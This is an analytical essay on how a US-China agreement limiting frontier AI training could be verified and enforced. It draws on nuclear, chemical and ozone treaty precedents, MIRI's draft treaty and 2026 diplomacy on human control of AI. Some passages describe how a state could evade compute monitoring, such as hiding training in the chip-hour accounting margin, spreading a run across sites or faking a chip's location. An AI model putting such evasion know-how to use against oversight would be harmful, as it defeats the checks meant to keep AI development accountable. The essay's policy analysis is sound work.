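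American officials have lately talked as if the AI race were worth winning. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that, after the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the race that "we must stay ahead", and President Trump said that whoever wins it "wins". Officials may say such things for effect, but these statements do not suggest a government that fears coming first. The argument about domestic power is also weaker for a leader who expects to hold that power. The trust dilemma probably describes how governments would think after a frightening accident better than it describes how they think now, so an agreement signed before such an accident should have monitoring strong enough for a prisoner's dilemma.

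### What verification can detect

An inspector checking a limit on AI training has to establish that a state's declared computing is what the state says it is, and that the state has no undeclared computing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the problem this way in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND. They consider only large operations, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months, and describe six methods that could each provide evidence largely independently of the others.

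| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | A log of what each chip has run | The other side may not trust the chip's supplier, and insecure older chips may need replacing |
| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | Traffic that doesn't match the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors that record power use and similar signals | Computing that the declared work doesn't account for | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for computers that both sides trust |
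| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that staff know about, including a hidden site | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict one another | People may lie well |
| National intelligence | Potentially any breach, including a hidden site | Adversarial, and hard for other countries to check |

The methods that rely on people are closest to ready. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical obstacle they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get around the chip features and external devices until engineers have spent some time building them and trying to break them.

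Scher and Thiergart (2024) reach a similar view in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Most of the technical methods they examine would need years of research first, but inspectors could already visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because only a few firms make the chips and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Chips could also report their own location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers in known places, but a state that extracted a chip's secret key could fake the result.

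Inspectors who know where chips are must still find out what the chips are doing, and one way is to account for chip-hours. In a hypothetical example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has about 7.2 million chip-hours a month, and the operator declares the jobs that used them. Inspectors rerun a sample of those jobs on computers both sides trust and can account for all but 5 per cent of the chip-hours, or 360,000 a month. If a forbidden training run takes 5 million chip-hours, a cheat hiding it in that margin would need about 14 months at this one site. With ten such sites and software that let them train one model together, the cheat would need about six weeks. The 5 per cent margin would be tolerable with one site and T at 5, but with ten sites and T at 20 it would be far too wide, and inspectors would have to narrow it or find the run in some other way.

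Restricting the links between sites would help. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips, so that a group could still answer users' questions but could hardly exchange the much larger amounts of data that joint training requires. They think engineers could do this with small changes to existing equipment and without reading anyone's code. Another proposal puts a tamper-resistant processor beside each chip to record or limit what the chip does. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one version would take less than two years to design and test, after which operators could add it to chips already in use.

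An agreement might also require safety tests before release. An inspector would then have to confirm that the tested model was the one the developer would deploy. Secure areas inside some existing chips could let approved test code run on a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, though a determined state might be able to break into them. The tests themselves would also still be immature.

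Engineers haven't yet built or seriously attacked many of these devices, so any figure for L is guesswork, but the physical steps set some limits. A state that needs a new data centre must spend at least a few months building it, and satellite images may reveal the construction before any training starts, but a state that turns an existing, declared data centre to forbidden work needs no construction. Continuous monitoring of data traffic might raise an alarm within days if it worked, whereas a whistleblower might speak up in the first week or never. L also includes the time the other government takes to act. After an alarm, officials have to rule out a fault, ask for an explanation and persuade their own leaders, and a cheat can drag out each of these steps. Arguing over the evidence could easily take longer than finding it, which is a problem if there are only two months to spare.

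### Who would do the checking

Nuclear inspections offer a model for checking AI data centres, but they were developed for materials that ordinary businesses rarely need (see the next section). The United States and China could instead inspect each other, or choose inspectors from countries that both accept. Either way, American as well as Chinese companies would have to let outsiders into their data centres, and they would fear for their trade secrets.

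Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring good enough to prove compliance often exposes too much else. The problem is worst when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and when it is used throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman concede that this makes arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed. They think a treaty aimed only at superintelligence could succeed, because a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres and would be distinguishable from most civilian work. That looks optimistic, because the firms nearest to the frontier train general-purpose models for ordinary customers, and a forbidden project might look exactly like the next product until quite late. Katzke and Futerman themselves note that training spread over many sites, or better algorithms,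 could make the largest projects harder to identify.

The United States and China would each rely on their own intelligence, which they can gather without the other's permission. Other countries would depend mainly on what one of the two chose to tell them. A claim based on secret sources is hard for a third government to assess, and the accuser may have its own reasons for making it. If the United States stopped taking part, its allies could lose both American restraint and much of their evidence about China. Staff programmes and inspections run jointly by several countries would give those countries their own evidence, provided both great powers still allowed access.

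David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, claims that the United States could not verify Chinese compliance. But several kinds of checking are technically possible, some of them immediately. Scher and Thiergart conclude that many agreements could probably be verified even at short notice, if governments want it enough and the monitored countries cooperate. Sacks is closer to right about today, when no inspectors are in place and the more discreet technical methods are unfinished, but he overstates the limits on what is possible. He also leaves out how much certainty a government needs, which depends on what it would lose if it were wrong. A government afraid of the technology itself might accept rough evidence, while one that expected a Chinese breach to leave it permanently behind would reject even very good evidence.

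### Leaving the agreement lawfully

A state that regrets an agreement can break it secretly or leave openly. An exit clause makes leaving openly easier and gives the other parties advance notice. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how such clauses work in weapons and environmental treaties and asked what an AI treaty should contain. None of the treaties surveyed includes conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how one party may withdraw, often after "extraordinary events" that have put its supreme interests at risk.

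Finke's hypothetical agreement caps the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. The NATO countries and China belong to it, and a few less capable states stay outside. Members cannot switch off one another's data centres, so in Finke's view they comply mainly for the sake of their reputations. (This may undersell the arrangement, since a member that cheats would also lose the others' restraint.)

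The four-month notice period is meant to let members leave in time to stay ahead if a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre to hold them. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre that Finke found takes 12 months, but one company had completed a frontier facility in about four. A member that gave notice on the day construction began would therefore be free by the time the outsider could start training. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. The period would change if members could block or foresee the outsider's purchases, or if builders became faster. If there were no such outsider, Finke wouldn't include a withdrawal clause.

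When a member gives notice that it will withdraw, the others learn of the change before it happens, unlike in a secret breach, and can prepare during the same four months. A government that intends to cheat won't give notice, but one that has changed its mind about the risks can leave without lying. Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI more often than about most subjects. A treaty that did not allow withdrawal might get fewer signatures and more secret breaches.

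An easy exit can also shorten the time allowed for catching a cheat, because the cheat has less future cooperation to lose. If it adds a 2 per cent chance each month that the agreement will end, d falls from 0.95 to about 0.93. With T at 5, the time allowed then drops from 13 months to nine.

A known end date weakens reciprocity. Neither side has anything to lose by cheating in the last month, so each expects the other to cheat then and has less reason to comply the month before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month. Real governments don't reason back through every month, but Finke expects developers to use the period just before an agreement expires to prepare for faster work. Finke still proposes a first term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out when it was safe to raise the limit. The parties could then accept the organisation's conditions, extend the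 agreement by two years or let it end. That gives them some reason to keep complying, as long as they think renewal is likely.

### How New START worked and then lapsed

The United States and Russia limited their long-range nuclear weapons without an outside enforcer. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. They exchanged data on their forces and notified each other of movements, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Each side accepted foreign inspectors at its bases because it wanted to inspect the other's. Either party could withdraw with three months' notice, but for more than a decade neither did. In 2021 they extended the treaty by five years, the longest extension its text permitted.

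Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation, alleging that the United States was not complying, and the United States withheld data and notifications in return. Both responded in kind, as the model would predict, although they said they would stay within the warhead limits. As the two sides exchanged less information, American officials became less able to say whether Russia was staying within those limits. The treaty expired in February 2026, and its terms allowed no further extension.

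Reciprocity kept the inspections and the limits going while both governments valued them. It could not protect the arrangement from a quarrel about something else, and once one side stopped cooperating, the other's matching response removed information that both might have used to repair the arrangement. Reciprocity was also easier to rely on here than it would be with AI. A few extra warheads would hardly have changed the balance between two arsenals of that size, so T was small and neither side needed to catch a breach within weeks. Finke's other bilateral example is closer to the problem of lasting advantage. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited defences against missiles. One reason President George W. Bush gave was the threat from terrorists and "rogue" states that the treaty didn't bind.

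### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks but have not yet accepted any limit that one could accuse the other of breaking. On 20 September 2026, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng agreed to hold a formal dialogue and set up what Bessent called an "incident line". Bessent told CNBC that he next wanted the two sides to agree on which dangers mattered most, such as uncontrollable agents or hackers who work for no state (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*).

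The presidents' summit in Washington a few days later ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). But each government then published a text that mentions both the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The two versions, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI.

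Bessent described a fuller agenda on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. Exchanging methods would help inspectors later and require little of either side, since neither would have to show the other a model or accept the other's verdict on one. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the governments go further and discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

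Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific economic summit. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's foreign ministry named no specific military limits. It adds that Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 to keep decisions on nuclear weapons in human hands.

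The new understanding appears to cover more than the 2024 one, but nobody could yet check compliance with it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. The governments would have to decide which operations count as major, and whether a commander who approves a whole campaign is involved enough in each strike.

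That week, Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he said afterwards that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and had agreed on some "joint guardrails", which he did not specify. Three days before the meeting, his administration had tightened the rules on remote access to advanced chips, and China had objected.

| Subject | What the governments have said | Position in early December 2026 |
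|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Both announced it in writing in September | Details still open when the presidents met in November; not known to be operating |
| AI dialogue | Both announced it in writing in September, after a first round of talks | Next round set for 27 November; outcome unknown |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent said on 10 November that he expected it | A plan |
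| Human control of major military action | Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting | No published text, definitions or monitoring |
| Military crisis communication | Both take part in working groups | Operating, with meetings in Washington and Shanghai in November |

The channel is the most concrete of the AI promises. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, published around the time of the Shenzhen meeting, reported that officials still had to define its details. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next dialogue was confirmed for 27 November and that the two countries were preparing for it within their economic and trade talks. It isn't clear whether officials met that day or, if they did, what they decided.

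The American and Chinese militaries have done more. They held two days of crisis-communication talks in Washington at the start of November and met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). But a memorandum on preventing accidents was progressing slowly because American officials disagreed.

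A working channel could still matter to a later agreement. In the repeated game, a state that mistakes an accident for cheating starts a race that neither side wanted, and a quick explanation might prevent that. If an AI agent broke into foreign computers, the government responsible could say so within hours. But the channel alone would not make the explanation believable, since a government that had cheated would use the same channel to deny it.

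The presidents' next chance to add anything is the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026), which would be their fourth meeting of the year.

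## Coercion by one great power or by two acting together

Reciprocity deters a state from cheating only if its rivals can respond by dropping limits that benefit it. A small country that secretly builds a nuclear weapon has little to fear from the United States resuming production, since the United States already has thousands of warheads. Stopping such a country takes *coercion*, meaning a threat to leave it worse off than if it had complied. States have long used coercion to enforce the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, and the most ambitious proposals for AI borrow from the treaty.

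The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and gets access to civilian nuclear technology in return. According to *Durable Institution Under Fire*, a paper published by Harvard's Belfer Center, more than 30 states have explored acquiring nuclear weapons, but only nine now have them. The paper adds that this success may be a product of the Cold War, when two superpowers dominated world politics and cooperated on the treaty.

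### From an inspection to an air strike

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites in states without nuclear weapons. Its inspectors check operators' records against their own measurements and install cameras and seals. They aim to detect within about a month if a state diverts enough weapons-usable material for one bomb, and governments then decide how to respond.

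| Step | Who acts | Whose will decides | What happened with Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | IAEA inspectors | The inspected state, which grants access, and any state that shares its intelligence | An exile group exposed a secret enrichment plant in August 2002 |
| Finding of non-compliance | The IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 states | A majority of the governments voting | September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions |
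| Referral to the UN Security Council | The same Board | A majority of the governments voting | February 2006 |
| UN sanctions | The Security Council | The five permanent members, any of which can veto | First sanctions in December 2006 |
| Force | Individual states | Whoever can strike and is willing to | Israeli and then American air strikes in June 2025 |

More than four years passed between the exposure of Iran's plant and the first UN sanctions, and gathering evidence took up only part of that time. Britain, France and Germany wanted to negotiate, the United States wanted to refer Iran to the Security Council sooner, and Russia and China held out for weaker measures. In the earlier example of an AI agreement with a strong temptation to cheat, the other side had about two months to respond.

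Sanctions on North Korea have depended on whether China and Russia would block them. In 1993 North Korea refused an inspection of two suspected waste sites, and the Board reported it to the Security Council. China opposed sanctions, so the Council only urged North Korea to comply. China voted for sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, and both China and Russia accepted much tougher ones in 2017, but they vetoed a further round in 2022. In 2024, while using North Korean munitions in Ukraine, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that tracked breaches of the existing sanctions.

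The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal designed it so that a veto could not block the return of UN sanctions. If any participant complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and a permanent member could veto that vote. The United States tried to use this clause in 2020, but most of the Council held that it had lost the right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany used it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. Russia and China refused to recognise them, and China was by far the largest buyer of Iranian oil. Three middle-sized powers could therefore restore the sanctions in law, but the effect on Iran still depended on China.

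In practice, a state can use force without anyone else's vote, but it may lose the ability to monitor the program it wanted to stop. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board again found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and American bombers followed nine days later. Iran, which had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade, then suspended cooperation with the agency. At the start of 2026, inspectors still hadn't returned to the bombed enrichment sites. At the end of February the United States and Israel attacked again, in a much wider war.

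### What changes in American policy did

A threat gives a government a reason to comply only if it can avoid punishment by complying. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that the United States has had trouble withholding punishment from governments that comply. Iraq dismantled its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, but, as CNAS (2019) points out, the sanctions stayed in place and the United States later overthrew its government.

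Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme for eight years in return for fuel and the promise of civilian reactors. It also started a secret enrichment programme. CNAS considers this a violation of the spirit of the deal, though one that followed American failures to deliver what Washington had promised. The United States abandoned the framework in 2002. North Korea left the NPT the following January and tested a bomb in October 2006. Given the secret programme, it might have tested one anyway, but the plutonium in that first test came from the facilities that the deal had frozen.

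President Trump restored American sanctions on Iran in 2018, while IAEA inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the nuclear deal's limits. The deal capped uranium enrichment at 3.67 per cent, but by 2021 Iran was enriching to 60 per cent. The United States was as powerful as before, and its sanctions badly hurt Iran's economy, but Iranian leaders now had good reason to doubt that complying would bring relief.

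The regime is known mostly for cases like these. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Collisions* (2012) described the regime as "a system in distress" and gave inadequate enforcement as one of the causes. The political scientist Nicholas Miller thinks such cases give a misleading picture of what coercion achieves.

### The evidence on sanctions

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of sanctions does most of its work on states that never start a weapons programme. Suppose 20 states would like a bomb, and 16 of them depend heavily on the United States. A believable threat stops those 16 before they begin. The other four go ahead, Washington sanctions all of them, and one gives in. A count of the sanctions imposed would show one success in four, although the policy had restrained 17 states out of 20. (The figures are invented,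 but this is the *selection effect* that he has in mind.)

Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller attributes most of this decline to deterrence by the threat of American sanctions. The turning point came in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote sanctions into law. He finds that the sanctions actually imposed were largely ineffective, although a country that already had a programme might stop if it depended on the United States and had underestimated the chance of punishment. He tested the argument on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions episodes, and the histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes.

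The drop is large, but the effect of American policy is hard to isolate because the main exporters of nuclear technology also began restricting sales in the mid-1970s, as Julia Macdonald notes in a set of reviews of Miller's later book (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). Miller's measure of dependence is also a problem because it includes American troops stationed in a country as well as trade and aid. A government hosting those troops may do without a bomb because it feels protected. I still expect threats to explain a good part of the decline, because South Korea and Taiwan felt far from safe and gave up programmes under American pressure.

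The argument only partly applies to AI. A threat has to be believable to work, but Congress has passed no law that would automatically punish a foreign government for training a dangerous model. The target also has to depend on the United States. Japan, Britain and the Gulf states do, but China, the country most likely to build such a model outside the United States, depends on it much less. In another article, Miller finds that having a civilian nuclear industry makes a state's secret work on weapons easier to detect and sanctions against it more damaging. A country with a large AI industry that relied on foreign customers and suppliers might likewise be easier to catch and more vulnerable to sanctions.

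### Two enforcers instead of one

For much of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union enforced the NPT together. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) presents a game-theoretic model of this cooperation and checks it against data on the superpowers' reactions when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it. Each superpower had found that allies with their own nuclear weapons became harder to control. If one let its allies have the weapons, the other would do the same, and both would lose influence without gaining on each other, so they did better by stopping everyone.

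The model also works only if most states comply willingly. Suppose each superpower values a world without new nuclear states at 100, and coercing one hold-out costs 20. If five states hold out, each superpower's share of the cost is 50, and enforcement is worth it. With 20 hold-outs, each share is 200, and neither superpower would enforce. Daniel Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, similarly argues that the superpowers could reduce the cost by mixing threats with bribes. Some states join for nothing, others need an extra payment, and only the most reluctant face punishment. Bell et al. (2023) list American successes of both kinds, including sanctions that deterred new programmes and persuading Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union.

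Coe and Vaynman report that the data support their predictions and that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation, contrary to earlier studies. Scholars have argued more about the motive. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that trouble with allies was decisive. He gives more weight to Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany and to the nuclear parity the Soviet Union had achieved, which made both sides vulnerable and keen to stabilise Europe. If Nuti is right, joint enforcement on AI may have to wait until Washington and Beijing each feel in danger from the other's systems.

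Even willing enforcers made exceptions. If the United States had punished Pakistan in the early 1980s, it would have lost a partner against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Harold Brown, then the American defence secretary, said of the objections to Pakistan's programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being". Kaplow (2015) argues that states deciding whether to punish a violator look at its wider record of joining security treaties to help judge the likely success and drawbacks of punishment. A sensible enforcer might well do this, but a government that considers itself a valued ally can then expect more leniency than the rules allow.

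Macdonald asks what would happen to the regime if the United States were no longer willing or able to enforce it, and whether China would collude as the Soviet Union did. *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (Quincy Institute, January 2026) argues that great-power competition is eroding the whole system, but that practical nuclear cooperation would still serve the strategic interests of the United States, China and Russia.

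More fundamentally, the nuclear bargain differs from most AI proposals in that the superpowers kept their own weapons while denying them to others. A similar AI cartel, in which American and Chinese companies kept building frontier models while their governments stopped everyone else, would suit both governments fairly well. But it would do little for safety, because the most dangerous models would probably come from those companies.

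### Chemical plants and biological laboratories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer precedent for inspecting private firms. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, carried out about 240 inspections of industrial sites a year before the pandemic. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

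The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, served as one of its three depositaries, and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention, but no penalty followed. Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992.

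From 1995, governments negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and might expose biodefence work and commercial secrets, and the other governments gave up. The Chemical Weapons Convention, however, suggests that American backing is not always decisive. It received its sixty-fifth ratification, which fixed the date it would take effect, while the United States was still outside. The Senate approved it five days before that date. American chemical companies had lobbied for it, partly because they would have lost exports if the United States had stayed out.

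Industry's consent therefore helps explain American backing. The chemical makers had taken part in trial inspections and helped design rules that protected their secrets, whereas drug companies resisted routine visits to their laboratories. The technology probably explains much of industry's attitude. A militarily useful chemical arsenal requires tonnes of material and identifiable ingredients, so an inspector can learn a lot from tanks, pipes and delivery records. A biological weapon can be grown from a vial in fermenters that also make vaccines, so inspectors would have to see more of a drug company's secrets and would learn less. With only two treaties, nobody can separate the three explanations cleanly, but technology seems to come first, followed by industry's attitude and then American backing.

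Training the largest AI models takes a huge industrial plant, as chemical production does, but a finished model is more like a vial of bacteria. Developers might accept inspectors who count chips and check declared training runs, provided the rules protected their secrets and applied to their rivals. Searching everyone's computers for copies of a leaked model would be much harder to agree on.

Even with inspections, states must still decide what to do about a violator. After a sarin attack near Damascus in 2013, the United States threatened to bomb Syria, then struck a deal with Russia under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. This was a notable success for joint coercion, but Syrian forces later used sarin and chlorine again. Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigation that had blamed them, and the convention's members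 did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

### An IAEA for AI

In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI proposed that something like the IAEA should eventually oversee efforts to build superintelligence, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the idea. An agency with permanent inspectors and agreed procedures could build up expertise that few governments have, and countries that distrust American or Chinese intelligence might believe its findings. Chips can also be counted, a little like nuclear material.

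The proposal addresses detection but not punishment. The IAEA's findings matter because powerful states sometimes act on them. If an AI agency reported to the Security Council, the United States and China could each veto action against themselves. The NPT also doesn't oblige the five recognised nuclear powers to accept inspections, although they have volunteered some sites. A similar exemption for the leading AI powers would cover nearly every frontier developer. The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget. In an AI counterpart, other governments could replace that money far more easily than access to American data centres.

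### A treaty with force written into it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, believes that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. Its researchers have drafted a complete treaty to prevent that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any new training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Further training of existing models could use at most 10^23. These limits are strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the 10^24 limit, by the estimates the paper cites.

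Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be of little use for a banned training run. But better algorithms have historically cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After three more years at that rate, the same 16 chips could reach the same ability in less than eight weeks. The draft therefore bans research that would make AI more capable or easier to train, and proposes checking compliance by interviewing researchers and placing auditors inside some organisations.

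An Executive Council, at first consisting of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A state accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions. Trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council would come before anything harsher, except in emergencies. The last resorts would be cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

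A single member could take these "protective actions" if it had credible evidence and its response was necessary and proportionate. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review the action but would not have to approve it first.

Scher and colleagues prefer to spell this out because a government contemplating a forbidden project should know what to expect. That is reasonable, since states have bombed nuclear sites without any agreed rules on when to do so or when to stop. Having two enforcers also strengthens the proposal, because almost every country depends on the United States or China for trade, technology or protection. Together, the two could threaten nearly any country in the way that worked in Miller's study. If they accepted MIRI's view, they would also see the danger as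 shared. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet, and propose building up to the agreement in stages.

The arrangement is weakest when one of the two powers is itself the suspect. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, would need the Council's consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues model the clause on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's own executive council votes against it within 12 hours, though no state has ever requested one. If either great power refused an inspection, the other would have only its own intelligence, economic pressure and the threat of attacking a nuclear-armed state. The agreement would therefore depend mostly on reciprocity between the two.

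Escalation is the other main worry. The draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. That makes sense if nobody knows where the danger starts, but a company somewhat over the limit could then give another state grounds to claim a right to attack. The requirement of proportionality should rule out most such attacks, but a government whose data centre had just been bombed might break its promise not to retaliate.

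### Whether some countries can stay outside

In a later post, MIRI's researchers argue that the agreement could work without every country in it. A coalition that included the United States, China and the main chip-making countries could deny advanced hardware to everyone else, and the chips already outside would wear out or become obsolete. The coalition would ban imports of outsiders' AI services and sabotage their prohibited projects. Members would get supervised computing power, and poorer members help with the costs. Members would also forbid their citizens to assist banned research anywhere, since a few experts who moved abroad could make a large difference.

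This is a reasonable answer to the fear that a single hold-out would ruin everything, provided the hold-out is small. The post offers North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat countries that defy such rules. They are awkward examples because North Korea got its bomb despite the sanctions, and the world has lived with it, whereas Scher and colleagues say that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. A policy that stops most states may therefore work well enough for nuclear weapons but still fail by the standard MIRI sets for AI.

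An American departure would test the plan much more severely. MIRI expects any member that leaves to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters. After that, the former member could still face protective actions if it raced for superintelligence. A small member might have to accept these terms, but it is hard to see who would make the United States dismantle its own AI industry.

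### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang assume that no such treaty is available. They argue that a state which saw a rival close to AI dominance would sabotage the rival's project instead of waiting to be overpowered. They call the resulting stand-off *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The options escalate from spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs to attacks on power supplies and, finally, missile strikes on data centres.

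The scheme is appealing because it does not require states to trust one another. Frontier data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide, and each government would be defending its own survival, so it would be less tempted to free ride. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in roughly this position, and want them to make it safer by agreeing on an escalation ladder, building data centres away from cities and allowing some inspection. The scheme also gives each enforcer another state to fear, which the MIRI draft does not.

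Coercion by attacking data centres requires accurate and timely intelligence. Suppose one large training run in 50 is a real bid for superintelligence, and analysts flag nine in ten of those but also one in 20 of the ordinary runs. Out of 100 runs, they would flag about seven, of which fewer than two would be real, so a government that attacked on every warning would hit an ordinary project almost three times out of four. If it waited for better evidence, it might act too late, because destroying a data centre achieves little once its owner has copied the finished model elsewhere.

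Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas a state that sabotages a rival's AI project has to strike first, over a project that may look like the next commercial product. The victim may not accept that the strike was defensive. The owner of a failed training run might also mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage. Even when sabotage succeeds, its effects may not last. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm with which the United States and Israel reportedly wrecked many Iranian centrifuges in 2010. Fifteen years later, the two countries were bombing Iran's nuclear programme.

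This form of deterrence would remain even if the United States refused to join any agreement, since China could still threaten American data centres. But the threat would restrain the United States only if American leaders believed that China would risk a war between nuclear powers to carry it out. Most other countries have no comparable means of sabotage and would have to hope that the two governments judged each other's intentions correctly.

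## Trade restrictions and the benefits of membership

A treaty needs less coercion if its members give one another something valuable, such as the right to trade, and deny it to everyone else. Staying out then costs a country money without any government having to take separate action against it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, works this way, and proposals for climate and AI agreements draw on its example.

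### How the ozone treaty treats outsiders

The treaty's first targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean circuit boards. The first signatories, 24 countries and the European Community, committed to halving them over 12 years. Members later agreed to phase them out completely and extended the treaty to nearly 100 chemicals.

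The Montreal Protocol's trade clause (UNEP, *Article 4*) required members to ban imports of the first controlled substances from non-members in 1990 and exports to them in 1993. Members also had to list products containing the substances and ban imports of those products from non-members. They could not give new subsidies or export credits for plants that would make the chemicals in non-member countries. A non-member could escape the bans if the members found that it was complying fully and had supplied the data, so the clause penalised countries more for non-compliance than for staying out. Taiwan, which could not join because most governments do not recognise it, followed the treaty's schedule anyway to protect its exports.

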